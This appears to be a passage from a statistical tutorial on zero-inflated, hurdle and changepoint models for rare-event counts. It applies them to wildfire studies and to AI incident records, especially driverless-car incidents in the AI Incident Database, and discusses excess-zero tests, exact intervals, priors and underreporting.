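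For fires, researchers can check that label against the weather. They usually relate π to the weather with a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, π / (1 − π). In the Spanish model, each extra degree in a month's highest temperature lowers the odds of a certain zero by about 12%, while humidity and days of heavy rain raise them. *Spatiotemporal prediction of wildfire extremes with Bayesian finite sample maxima* (Joseph, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) found no large fires in the most humid months of its US training data, those with an average daily minimum humidity above 60%. The years held back for testing contained 299 such months across all regions. For 298 of these, the model's 95% prediction interval contained only zero, and no large fires occurred in any of the 298.

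### Whether and how many: hurdle models

A hurdle model has two parts. One gives the probability q that a cell has at least one fire. The other gives the number of fires in cells that have any, using a Poisson or negative binomial distribution with the zero removed. P(0) is therefore 1 − q. In the Poisson version, the mean is qμ / (1 − e^(−μ)), where μ is the mean of the Poisson distribution before the zero is removed.

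With q = 0.311 and μ = 1.5, the hurdle model reproduces the zero-inflated column of the table exactly. However, the zero-inflated model splits the 689 zeros into 600 that were certain and 89 that occurred by chance, while the hurdle model does not make this distinction. The fits also differ when weather is added to each part of the models. A hurdle model suits a process in which one set of causes determines whether anything happens and another determines how much. It can also describe data with fewer zeros than a Poisson distribution predicts.

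The formulas for the whole family are below. In the last row, m stands for the mean.

| Model | Mean | Variance | Probability of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | μ | μ | e^(−μ) |
| Negative binomial | μ | μ + μ²/r | (r / (r + μ))^r |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | (1 − π)μ | (1 − π)μ(1 + πμ) | π + (1 − π)e^(−μ) |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | (1 − π)μ | (1 − π)μ(1 + πμ + μ/r) | π + (1 − π)(r / (r + μ))^r |
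| Poisson hurdle | m = qμ / (1 − e^(−μ)) | m(1 + μ − m) | 1 − q |

When exposure changes over time, a two-part model has to account for it in both parts. Joseph and colleagues included land area as an offset for μ but not for π, which does little harm when a region's area stays fixed. But if a model of a growing robotaxi fleet treated miles driven the same way, doubling the miles would double μ and leave π unchanged, so the model would predict the same minimum share of months without incidents however much the cars drove. An analyst would have to let π fall as exposure rises. In a hurdle model, q would have to rise with exposure for the same reason.

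### How well the models predict fires

Joseph and colleagues used 10,736 US fires of more than 405 hectares (1,000 acres) from 1984 to 2016. Their cells were 84 "ecoregions", areas with similar climate and vegetation. They fitted four count models to the years up to 2009 and tested them on 2010 to 2016. The models could include humidity, temperature, rainfall, wind and housing density, with effects that could be nonlinear and differ between regions. The score in the table is the log likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the actual counts. Scores closer to zero are better.

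| Count model | Score on withheld years |
|---|---|
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | −3,671 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | −4,093 |
| Negative binomial | −4,298 |
| Poisson | −4,572 |

Adding zero inflation to the Poisson model improved it more than adding the negative binomial's extra variance did, and adding both worked best. The model with both was also the only one to reproduce the share of zeros, the largest count and the total number of fires. The researchers compared the models using a fast approximate fitting method and refitted only the best one with a slower, more exact method. However, the gaps between the scores are large.

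The study reports 99% coverage for counts, meaning 98.8% of the actual counts fell inside the model's 95% prediction intervals. This is less impressive than it sounds because most region-months have few or no large fires, and an interval of zero to zero in a wet month is easy to get right. Whenever the model missed, the actual count was above the interval, so the model fails in the busiest months, when a fire service needs it most. The worst miss was in the northern Rockies in August 2015, when 36 large fires burned and the interval's upper limit was 22.

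Predicting the size of fires was harder. The 95% intervals contained 93% of fires, and three-quarters of the fires outside them were larger than predicted. The 2011 Wallow Fire in Arizona burned 228,000 hectares, but the upper limit of its interval was about 21,000. The fire began on 29 May, so the model used May's weather even though the fire burned mainly in June. With June's hotter, drier weather, the interval for the month's largest fire would have included it. Across all the withheld years, the 99% intervals for each month's largest fire contained only 77% of those fires. However, the predicted total area burned was within half a percent of the actual total.

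The Spanish model is also a zero-inflated negative binomial. It adds random effects, which are adjustments for each month of the year and each province, estimated from the data. Bugallo and colleagues fitted it to data from 2002–2014 and used it to predict 2015. The prediction intervals contained the actual count in 88% to 98% of provinces, depending on the month. These national figures hide much larger differences between provinces, and in the worst provinces the intervals contained the actual count in no more than two months of the year. The model's 82 most extreme errors all came from six provinces in the north-west, where it tends to predict too few fires in summer.

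*A spatial Poisson hurdle model with application to wildfires* (Kasin and Papastathopoulos, 2020) applies a hurdle model to two months of severe wildfires, September 2015 in Indonesia and December 2019 in Australia. It divides each country into squares half a degree wide, about 55 kilometres at the equator. For each square, it counts the days on which satellites measured heat from a fire, so a week-long fire counts seven times. Each square has two random effects, one for whether it had any fire days and one for how many, and both depend on the neighbouring squares.

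The model predicted too many fires in squares with few fires in both countries, and too few in the worst-hit Australian squares. Much of the error came from the model's dependence on neighbouring squares, which smoothed three separate clusters of Australian fires into a single band along the coast. Kasin and Papastathopoulos checked the model only on the data they had fitted it to, so these results probably overstate its accuracy.

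Other researchers model counts and burned area together, because a dry month can bring both more fires and bigger ones. *Anthropogenic and meteorological effects on the counts and sizes of moderate and extreme wildfires* (Lawler and Shaby, 2024) combines a zero-inflated negative binomial for counts with a separate distribution for sizes. A shared monthly random effect links the two, with a strength and direction that can differ by region. Lawler and Shaby fitted the model to data from 1995–2015 and tested it on the five years before and the five years after.

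Lawler and Shaby criticise Joseph and colleagues for drawing conclusions about the largest fires from distributions that don't suit extremes. Their own size distribution is designed for extremes, but their model still overestimates the burned area in some regions, and they don't know why. Both studies used the same source of fire data, but π has a different meaning in Lawler and Shaby's count model. In the best of the six versions they compared, π varied by region but did not depend on the weather, so a certain zero reflects the kind of place rather than a wet month.

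*Joint Modeling and Prediction of Massive Spatio-Temporal Wildfire Count and Burnt Area* (Zhang, Krainski and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry to a prediction contest. The entry modelled fire counts and burnt area jointly, with a separate part for whether any fire occurred. The contest withheld 80,000 monthly fire counts for entrants to predict, and more than 60% of the remaining counts were zeros. The model's error score for counts was 3,499, which was 37% lower than the 5,565 for the organisers' Poisson regression. The model also included random effects for place and time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the separate treatment of zeros.

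### Why these models suit fires

Fire researchers have enough data to estimate many weather effects and still hold back whole years for testing. Joseph and colleagues fitted their models to about 26,000 region-months, and the contest data covered more than half a million cell-months. With only one or two hundred observations, a model with unmeasured differences in fire rates would explain the empty months about as well as a model in which some months are certain to have no fires.

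The land area also stays the same, so growth in exposure can't produce a rising trend in fires.

Weather services measure humidity and temperature whether or not anyone reports a fire, so researchers have independent evidence about why a month was quiet. Joseph and colleagues and Bugallo and colleagues both tested their models with the actual weather of the years they were predicting. This is somewhat easier than real forecasting, so the results show how well weather explains fires rather than how well anyone could have predicted them a year ahead.

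Satellites can detect heat or burned ground where nobody filed a report, which gives researchers a second source to compare with the reports. But the satellite data are less independent of those reports than they seem, for reasons explained below.

### Fire records are administrative too

Much of what researchers know about US fires still comes from written reports. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021), one set of national totals comes from status reports on individual fires, and another comes from annual reports by state and federal agencies, each covering the land in its own jurisdiction.

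*Sources and implications of bias and uncertainty* (Short 2015) describes how much the coverage of these records has changed. The area covered by the Forest Service's annual summaries, and so the recorded exposure, more than tripled between 1926 and 1983, though the land itself did not change. Until 1966, the summaries covered only about half of the federal land in the 11 westernmost states of the contiguous US, because they left out the Bureau of Land Management's rangelands. Some researchers have corrected for this by scaling up the burned area in proportion to the missing land. That assumes the missing land burned at the same rate, which is doubtful because much more of it was grass and shrub than forest.

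The definition of a wildfire also changed. Early Forest Service summaries included millions of hectares of deliberate burning on land without organised fire protection, and later ones excluded such burning. Some totals look wrong. The summaries list about 800,000 hectares burned in Texas in each of four years between 1976 and 1983, but Short found no other records, not even press reports, to support this. Those figures make up between 35% and 50% of the national total in those years. For Alaska in 1977, the summary gives 40,000 hectares, while other sources give about 900,000.

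Large fires can be missing too. According to an earlier account cited by Short, most of the fires missing from the early years of the Forest Service's computer archive, which starts in 1970, were very large ones that were still burning well after staff had completed the annual report. Raising the severity threshold can therefore make the records less complete when the worst events take longest to close.

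Joseph and colleagues used the same satellite record as Lawler and Shaby, and it has a related weakness. The staff who compile it map burn scars from satellite images, but they use fire reports to choose which images to examine. The maps will therefore probably omit an unreported fire unless the staff notice its scar while mapping another one. Gaps in the image archive cause further omissions. For 1996 and 1997 together, the maps show one fire of 444 hectares in Alaska, although other sources put the area burned at more than a million hectares.

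Satellites that detect heat don't depend on reports in this way, but they miss many small or brief fires, and sometimes even grassland fires of more than 2,000 hectares. They also don't distinguish wildfires from fires that farmers or foresters started on purpose. Short estimates that deliberate burning may account for 80% of the area burned in the US in a given year.

Even a careful merger of the paper records leaves gaps. *A spatial database of wildfires in the United States, 1992-2011* (Short, 2014) combined nearly 1.6 million records from dozens of federal, state and local systems and removed duplicates where several agencies had reported the same fire. Short calls the result "necessarily incomplete" in some respects. *Historical reconstructions of California wildfires vary by data source* finds that a database of fire perimeters, a widely used kind of source, missed most of California's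 fires and is a poor guide to how often they happen.

These problems limit what the good test results can prove. A test on withheld years compares a model's predictions with later records, not with all the fires that burned. If the records miss the same share of fires throughout, the model can pass without revealing the gap. A change in reporting is also hard to detect. In Spain, the share of province-months without a recorded fire fell from 14% in 2002–2006 to 10% in 2007–2012, even though the model's expected count for burnable months fell by about 16% after allowing for weather. Fires may have spread to quieter provinces, or those provinces may have started recording small fires more fully, and the count model fits either explanation.

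Joseph and colleagues avoided the worst of these problems by starting in 1984 and counting only large fires. AI incident data meet fewer of the conditions that helped them.

| Condition | Wildfires | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Many observations | About 26,000 region-months in the models of Joseph and colleagues | 128 months and 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database's driverless-car series |
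| Stable exposure | Land area is fixed, although the area in US fire reports grew for decades | Estimated US driverless mileage more than tripled from 2024 to 2025; most other AI products have no direct measure of exposure |
| Causes measured separately from reports | Weather services record humidity, temperature, rain and wind | Weather and road type for cars; for chatbots, the main figures on harmful replies come from the developers |
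| Certain zeros with a known cause | Wet months and land with nothing to burn | Places and months in which nobody used the system; any other empty month may only mean that nobody submitted a report |
| A second detector | Satellites, although fire reports guide the US burn-scar maps | Police crash records for cars; usually nothing for chatbot conversations |
| A constant definition | Fires above 405 hectares since 1984; older totals mix in deliberate burning | Thresholds differ between databases, and the US crash-reporting threshold rose in June 2025 |

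## Checking for excess zeros and estimating a rate from few incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no driverless-car incident in 73 (57%) of the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. A constant rate and chance explain nearly all of these empty months, so they give little reason to use a model in which some months are certain to have no incidents. The series has 75 incidents, an average of 0.586 a month, and a Poisson distribution with that mean predicts that e^(−0.586) = 55.7% of months will have none. That is 71 months, two fewer than the actual number.

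The share of zeros also depends on the unit of time. The same 75 incidents leave at least 98% of days empty, while a Poisson distribution predicts that 17% of quarters and almost no years will be empty. A percentage of zeros therefore means little unless an analyst compares it with the mean for the same unit.

### A variance from a different series

The series comes from Abraham and colleagues, who state in an appendix that the variance of their incident data is 12 to 14 times the mean. A ratio that high would rule out a Poisson model, but these counts can't vary so much. The most uneven way to spread 75 incidents over 55 months puts one incident in each of 54 months and 21 in the remaining month, and even then the variance is only about six times the mean. No month in the series has more than four incidents, which lowers the maximum ratio to about 1.5.

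A later appendix to the same paper counts incidents by the date they happened and gives a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. The ratio is 1.2, which the paper calls modest compared with its analysis by report date. (The mean is slightly above 0.586, probably because it includes an upward adjustment to the most recent counts for late reports.) The larger ratio almost certainly describes press reports. The 75 incidents produced 565 reports, or 4.4 a month, so a ratio of 12 to 14 would mean a variance of 53 to 62. The appendix with the larger ratio also gives a forecasting model's residual variance as 65, which is plausible for press reports but far too large for monthly incident counts between 0 and 4.

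The difference matters because articles cluster even if crashes don't. Applying the larger ratio to the incident counts would make the standard errors about three and a half times too large.

Abraham and colleagues rejected zero-inflated models because the negative binomial "adequately captured overdispersion". The decision was right, although the incident counts had hardly any overdispersion. Moving from a Poisson to a negative binomial model raised the log likelihood only from −132.49 to −132.39, and the authors conclude that a Poisson process describes the series well.

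### Comparing predicted and observed zeros

To judge a gap of two months, an analyst needs to know how much the number of empty months varies by chance. A score test published by van den Broek in 1995, which the *zero.test* function carries out in the statistical language R, divides the squared gap by its variance:

(n₀ − n × p₀)² / (n × p₀ × (1 − p₀) − n × m × p₀²)

Here n is the number of months, n₀ the number of months without incidents, m the mean monthly count and p₀ = e^(−m). The first term in the denominator is the variance the number of zeros would have if the true mean were known. The second term reduces that variance because m is estimated from the same counts. For the AIID series, the result is 1.76² / (31.6 − 23.2) = 0.37. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in 20. With its 75 incidents, the series would have needed 77 empty months to reach that value.

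This form of the score test assumes the same expected count every month. Wilson and Einbeck, in *A new and intuitive test for zero–modification*, let it vary. They fit the regression, calculate each month's probability of a zero, and compare the observed number of zeros with the distribution these probabilities imply. Under the rising trend that Abraham and colleagues fitted, the chance of an empty month falls from about 73% in 2014 to 34% in early 2025. The monthly chances still add up to about 71 expected empty months.

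Wilson and Einbeck also warn that extra zeros pull down the estimated mean, which raises the predicted number of zeros and hides part of the excess. An alternative is to estimate μ from the non-empty months alone. The AIID's 55 non-empty months average 1.36 incidents, which implies a μ of 0.66 and a prediction of 66 empty months. The excess grows to seven months, but the number of empty months would vary by nearly six through chance even if μ were known exactly.

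| Model | Predicted empty months |
|---|---|
| Poisson, constant rate | 71 |
| Poisson, rising trend | 71 |
| Poisson, mean estimated from non-empty months | 66 |
| Negative binomial, r = 2 | 77 |
| Observed | 73 |

The negative binomial in the table uses the dispersion that Abraham and colleagues selected. It predicts more months with no incidents than there were, so there are no excess zeros to justify adding a separate probability that a month is certain to have none.

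Fitting a zero-inflated Poisson model to this series still gives an estimate of 0.11 for π, which implies that about 14 of the 73 empty months are certain zeros. But the model's log likelihood is less than 0.2 higher than that of the plain Poisson. The software prints an estimate of π whether or not the data support one, so a reader could easily mistake those 14 months for evidence of excess zeros.

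Residual plots can reveal problems that the number of zeros doesn't. A residual is the actual count minus the predicted one, usually divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the residuals drift over time, the model doesn't account for a change in the rate. A few very large ones suggest that incidents cluster. Abraham and colleagues found no drift, but their largest residuals were bigger than the model predicts, which they attributed to periods of crisis such as those after fatal crashes. When counts run only from 0 to 4, the points fall into five bands, which makes the plot hard to read. It is easier to simulate many series from the fitted model and check whether the real one looks unusual. Under a constant Poisson rate, about a third of simulated series contain a month with four or more incidents.

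Testing predictions on withheld data is of little use here, though it clearly separated the wildfire models. The Poisson and zero-inflated Poisson models differ by less than 0.2 in log likelihood over all 128 months, so the result of a test on two or three withheld years would depend mostly on chance.

### Why the Vuong test is invalid here

Researchers often use Vuong's 1989 test to choose between a zero-inflated model and its ordinary counterpart, but Wilson (2015) showed in *The misuse of the Vuong test for non-nested models* that this is a mistake. The test divides the difference between the two models' log likelihoods by an estimate of its standard error, and the result should follow a normal distribution centred on zero if the models fit equally well. The help page of a widely used R package gives comparing zero-inflated with ordinary Poisson as an example of the test's use, and the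 statistical program Stata offers the test as an option.

The normal distribution depends on conditions that these models don't meet. An ordinary Poisson is a zero-inflated Poisson with π = 0, which is the lowest value π can take. In many samples without excess zeros, the best estimate of π is zero and the two models fit identically, so the test statistic is zero too. Wilson simulated 100,000 samples of 100 Poisson counts, and the lowest value of the statistic was −0.00082, whereas a normal distribution centred on zero would give a negative value half the time.

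Modelling π with a logistic regression doesn't help, because the estimate can still get arbitrarily close to zero, even though it can never equal zero exactly. Common corrections for the number of parameters don't help either, because they shift the distribution without changing its shape.

Even if the mathematics worked, the test's null hypothesis would still be that both models are equally far from the truth, not that the data have no excess zeros. An analyst who fails to reject it learns only that neither model clearly fits better.

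A likelihood ratio test for excess zeros is valid if the analyst allows for π = 0 being at the edge of the parameter's range, which lowers the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 2.71. The test statistic is twice the difference in log likelihood. For the AIID series it is 0.37, which is below the threshold. The 2.71 threshold is approximate in small samples. When Wilson and Einbeck simulated sets of 40 counts with a mean of 0.8, the correct threshold was 2.34.

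### The objection from road-crash research

Road-safety researchers argued about zero-inflated models long before anyone applied them to AI incidents. A study of accidents in Washington State in the 1990s divided roads into safe and unsafe segments, and its zero-inflated models fitted better than ordinary ones. Lord, Washington and Ivan (2005), in *Poisson, Poisson-gamma and zero-inflated regression models of motor vehicle crashes*, objected that such a model implies some roads are perfectly safe. They argued that every passing vehicle has some chance of crashing, and that this chance varies between vehicles. They simulated crashes on that basis, with no perfectly safe roads, and still got excess zeros, which came from low exposure or from units of time and space that were too small.

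They recommend choosing better units, adding explanatory variables and allowing for unmeasured differences between sites. *The negative binomial–Lindley distribution as a tool for analyzing crash data*, from the same field, proposes a distribution that copes with many zeros. Its long-term mean is never zero, so the model doesn't have to treat any road as perfectly safe.

The critics accept that zero-inflated models often fit crash data better, as *Markov switching models* (2008) notes in a summary of the dispute, but they object that the models don't let a road move between the safe and unsafe states over time. *Zero-state Markov switching count-data models* (2008) proposes models that allow this. It also points out that a zero-inflated model can't directly estimate whether a particular road is in the safe state or has had no crashes by chance.

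The objection is persuasive when the goal is to estimate risk. A better fit shows that the counts contain more zeros than the simpler model predicts, but it doesn't show that a safe state exists. The objection also applies to the AIID series, because driverless mileage grew roughly a hundredfold over the period and the early months had little exposure. It matters less for prediction, because a model can forecast well even if it wrongly assumes that incidents were impossible in some periods.

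Some data contain zeros whose meaning researchers can state in advance. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia* (2025) models the number of deaths in each recorded conflict event. In that model, a "certain" zero stands for an event that nobody expects to be deadly, such as a peaceful demonstration. "Certain" is a little strong, since demonstrations can turn deadly, but a reader can at least look up the type of event.

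### What an empty month can mean

Blasco‐Moreno, Pérez‐Casany and colleagues (2019), in *What does a zero mean?*, advise ecologists to classify their zeros before choosing a model. In a count of insects on plants, a zero is random if the insects could have been there but weren't, structural if the insect never feeds on that plant, and false if the observer mistook the insect for a seed or came in the wrong season. Zero-inflated models are justified only if structural zeros make sense, and researchers should remove false zeros before the analysis.

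In AI incident records, a month can be certain to have no entry for at least three reasons.

| Reason for the certain zero | What equals zero | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was using the product | Exposure (E) | Leave the month out of the rate |
| No duty to report was in force | Reporting probability (p), in a database filled only by that duty | Start the series when the duty began |
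| The editors were not adding entries | Reporting probability (p) | Check when the database received and published entries |

We can learn about risk from a month with no recorded incidents only if the product was unavailable, because people who couldn't use it couldn't be harmed by it. Even then, we learn nothing about how dangerous the product is when people use it. The other two reasons for a month with no recorded incidents produce what Blasco‐Moreno and colleagues call false zeros. For example, the federal crash files contain no driverless-car crashes from 2019 because the reporting order dates from 2021.

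A count model can't distinguish between the reasons a month has no recorded incidents, because they all produce the same zero in the data. If an analyst fits a zero-inflated model and interprets π as the probability of a safe month, that probability will include months with no entries only because the database's editors were on holiday.

None of the reasons in the table is a good explanation for the AIID's empty driverless-car months as a group. Companies were already testing on public roads in 2014, and the database doesn't depend on a legal duty to report. Editors' habits may account for some empty months, but the counts can be explained without them. Crashes still happened in those months, and California alone received collision reports in almost every month from 2019 onwards. The Poisson calculation shows that the records behave like rare, independent entries, but not whether they are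 rare because crashes are rare or because few crashes reach the database.

### Estimating a rate from a handful of events

The symmetrical "plus or minus" intervals in most statistical software fail when there are few events. For two events, the usual formula, 2 ± 1.96 × √2, gives an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, but a count can't be negative. Abraham and colleagues had the same problem when they forecast the AIID series with a model designed for continuous data. It predicted 0.8 incidents a month, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.5.

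The exact Poisson interval, used earlier for Waymo's 64 crashes, works for any count. Its limits come from the chi-squared distribution, which most spreadsheets include. For k events, the lower limit on the expected count is half the 2.5% point of the distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point with 2k + 2. Dividing both by exposure gives the limits for the rate. The last column below gives a one-sided 95% upper limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, for analysts who only want to know how high the rate could be.

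| Events | 95% interval for the expected count | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 10.51 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 16.96 |

For Waymo's two crashes in Austin, the interval runs from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The human rate there was 3.48, so the data are consistent with Waymo's cars crashing anywhere from about one-eighth as often as human drivers to nearly four times as often.

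An exact interval accounts only for random variation in the number of incidents. Abraham and colleagues divide 39 AIID incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, which gives 1.67 per million miles, with an exact interval of 1.2 to 2.3. However, some of the incidents happened outside California, while the miles are all Californian, and the database misses most minor collisions. No interval calculated from the 39 incidents can correct either problem, and Abraham and colleagues advise caution in comparing their figure with the human crash rate.

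### Estimating a rate from no events

When there are no events at all, the estimated rate is zero, but the data still limit how high the true rate could be. The Poisson probability of seeing nothing is e^(−Eλ). Setting it to 5% gives Eλ = 3.00, since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. The upper 95% limit is therefore

λ = 3 / E

which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10 million chatbot sessions produce no serious incident, the limit is 0.3 per million sessions. A higher true rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time.

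The rule also gives the exposure needed to support a safety claim. To show that its fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need the fleet to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. That is more than Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

The rule of three assumes that events are independent. If all sessions run on the same version of a model, they may all share a flaw or all lack it. The random factor G from the negative binomial model can represent this dependence. If a single value of G, with r = 2, applies to the whole period, the upper limit on the long-run average rate rises from 3 / E to 6.9 / E. Ten million sessions on one version are weaker evidence about future versions than the same number spread over many versions.

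A category can also have zero incidents because of how they were coded. Using the AIID's field for national-security impact, Abraham and colleagues graded 33 of its driverless-car incidents negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. Yet they acknowledge that these incidents include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and a fatal Uber crash in 2018. If no incidents are counted as severe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one severe incident every 43 months. Counting the two known deaths as severe raises the limit to one every 20 months.

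### Adding prior knowledge

The rule of three uses nothing but the current data. An analyst who knows something about similar products can include it with Bayesian methods, which start from a distribution of plausible rates, called the prior, and update it with the data. For Poisson counts, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and its mean is a / b. Multiplying it by the Poisson probability of k events, which is proportional to λ^k × e^(−Eλ), gives another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + E. The updated mean is

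(a + k) / (b + E)

The prior therefore works much like having already observed *a* events in *b* units of exposure. The table shows what different priors imply after 10 million sessions with no events. The last two columns are rates per million sessions.

| Prior | a | b (million sessions) | Updated mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: all rates equally plausible | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
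| Jeffreys's prior, a common default | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Similar product: 2 events in 2 million sessions | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Optimistic: 1 event in 50 million sessions | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Supposedly vague | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The flat prior reproduces the rule of three exactly. The "vague" prior puts most of its weight on rates very close to zero, although its small parameters make it look harmless. When no events have been observed, its upper limit is about 900 times lower than the flat prior's. A company that wanted to look safe could get almost any answer by choosing a and b.

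The choice of prior matters much less once there are events. With 40 events in the same 10 million sessions, the flat, Jeffreys and vague priors all give means between 4.0 and 4.1 per million, and the prior based on a similar product lowers the mean only to 3.5. The optimistic prior still lowers the mean to 0.7, because its 50 million imagined sessions outweigh the 10 million real ones. When events are few or absent, analysts should publish the result under several priors and explain where each one comes from. A prior based on another product's database records also carries over that database's gaps.

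### When most events go unrecorded

So far, k has been the number of events. A database supplies records, whose expected number is E × λ × p. After zero records, the 95% limit applies to that whole product, so the limit on the rate is

λ = 3 / (p × E)

If one in ten serious incidents is recorded, the upper limit on the rate after zero records in 10 million sessions is 3 per million sessions. It would be 0.3 per million if every incident were recorded. The other limits in the table of exact intervals need the same correction. For two records, the upper limit is 6.3 / (p × E), where p is the share of incidents recorded and E is the exposure, here the number of sessions.

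The zero count gives no information about p. If an analyst knows only that p is between 2% and 50%, the upper limit is between 0.6 and 15 per million, and more sessions without a record would not narrow that 25-fold range. If p could be zero, there is no upper limit.

False zeros also affect this calculation. When p changes from month to month, the analyst has to multiply each month's exposure by that month's p and add up the results. A month in which nobody was adding entries contributes nothing, however many people used the product. Suppose the 10 million sessions were spread evenly over ten months, but editors worked in only four of those months and recorded a tenth of the serious incidents that happened in them. The records then cover the equivalent of 0.4 million fully observed sessions, and the limit rises to 7.5 per million, 25 times the figure from the simple rule of three.

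## Modelling a rate that changes over time

The exact intervals and the rule of three estimate one rate for the whole period. Over more than a year or two, that is rarely realistic for AI incidents, because the products and their users change. Statisticians call a rate that changes over time nonstationary. To model one, an analyst has to decide how much the rate can change over time. An analyst who allows too little change will miss real shifts in the rate, but allowing too much makes random variation look like a real shift.

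| Model | How the rate moves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear trend | By the same percentage every month | A few dozen events |
| Trend with a bend | By one percentage until a chosen date, then by another | A reason for the date that doesn't come from the counts |
| Smooth curve | Gradually, in any direction | Plenty of events throughout the period |
| Random walk | By a small random step each month | Enough events to tell the steps from Poisson luck |
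| Changepoints | In sudden jumps, with a constant rate between them | A penalty that sets how large a jump must be |
| Hidden Markov model | Back and forth between a few fixed levels | Several visits to each level |

### Trends and bends

A log-linear trend adds time to the count regression:

log(μ) = log(E) + a + b × t

Here t is the number of months since the start, and the rate grows by a factor of e^b each month. Abraham and colleagues fitted a trend like this to the AIID's driverless-car series, without the exposure term. The expected count grew by about 12% a year (95% interval 3% to 22%), or roughly 3.5-fold over the whole period. Driverless mileage grew roughly a hundredfold over the same years, so records per mile fell by more than 95%. The cars may have become safer, or the press may have lost interest in minor crashes.

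A bend lets the growth change at a date T:

log(μ) = log(E) + a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The monthly growth factor is e^b before T and e^(b + c) afterwards. This adds only one parameter if T comes from outside the data, such as the date of a new law. An analyst who instead tries every month and keeps the one that fits best will often find a convincing change in growth rate where there is none, and the usual significance test for c doesn't correct for this search.

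### Smooth curves and drifting rates

A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, usually with a penalty on sharp turns. Lawler and Shaby used splines to model the effect of each weather variable on US fires, and the same method works for time. Splines are least reliable at the ends of a series, where they have data on only one side, and this includes the latest months, which are usually the ones people care about.

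A random walk makes no assumption about direction. Each month's log rate equals the previous month's plus a random step:

log(λ this month) = log(λ last month) + step

The best forecast is then today's rate, and its uncertainty grows over time. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10% a month, the 95% range after one year runs from half to twice today's rate. After five years, it runs from about one-fifth to 4.6 times today's rate.

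Lawler and Shaby used a version that pulls the rate back towards a baseline. Only a fraction of each month's deviation carries over to the next month, and their prior favours a fraction of around 0.2. This is reasonable for fires because the weather variables in the model already explain much of the slower change.

The forecasting model that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the driverless-car counts also lets the level drift. After each new monthly count, the estimate moves only about 5% of the way from the forecast to that count. The model therefore treats nearly all of the monthly variation as noise, which fits the earlier finding that a Poisson model with a constant rate explains the months with a count of zero.

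### Changepoints and the PELT algorithm

A changepoint model divides the series into segments, each with its own constant level. More segments always fit better, so the method charges a penalty, β (beta), for each changepoint and looks for the division with the lowest total:

total cost = misfit within the segments + β × number of changepoints

*Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) calls a penalty linear when it is proportional to the number of changepoints.

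Twelve invented monthly counts illustrate the effect of the penalty: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 4. Misfit here is the sum of squared distances from each segment's mean. A single segment has a misfit of 24.25, and a break after the sixth month reduces this by 18.75, to 5.5. The next best break, just before the final 4, reduces it by only another 1.2. Any penalty between 1.2 and 18.75 therefore gives exactly one changepoint. With a penalty of 1, the method would also report a jump in the last month, based only on a count of 4 after a count of 2.

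*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an efficient way to find the best division. PELT goes through the series one month at a time and finds the lowest possible total, up to that month, of the misfit plus β for each changepoint. It tries each earlier month as the date of the last changepoint. The total for each option is the lowest total up to that changepoint, which PELT has already calculated, plus the misfit since then, plus β.

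PELT stops considering a month as the last changepoint once a later month is certain to do at least as well. Let F(t) be the lowest cost up to month t. If F(t) plus the misfit from t to a later month s is at least F(s), then a last changepoint at s will do at least as well as one at t for every month after s, so PELT can drop t. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) also explains this rule. It applies as written when misfit is a sum of squares or a negative log likelihood. With other measures, a constant may have to be added to F(t) plus the misfit before comparing it with F(s). PELT still gives the same answer as comparing every possible division.

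Speed hardly matters for incident data, since a 128-month series needs only about 8,000 comparisons even without pruning. The choice of penalty matters far more. For the driverless-car series, Abraham and colleagues chose a penalty that made the breaks line up with known events, so the match is not evidence that the events had any effect.

PELT also gives no margin of error for the dates of the breaks it finds, and it represents a steady rise as a series of steps. When misfit is measured by squared distance, PELT tends to find too many breaks in busy periods, because Poisson counts vary more when their mean is higher.

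### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model assumes that the process is in one of a few states, each with its own rate, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. The analyst sees the counts but has to infer the states from them. The Markov switching models for road crashes described earlier are hidden Markov models.

Suppose a calm state produces 0.3 incidents a month and a crisis state produces 3. A month with 2 incidents is 6.7 times as likely in a crisis state as in a calm one. But if the previous month was calm, and 95% of calm months are followed by another calm month, the chance that a crisis has begun is only 26%. If a crisis has an 80% chance of continuing into the next month, a second month with 2 incidents raises the chance to 69%. The model therefore reacts more slowly to a single bad month than a simple threshold would.

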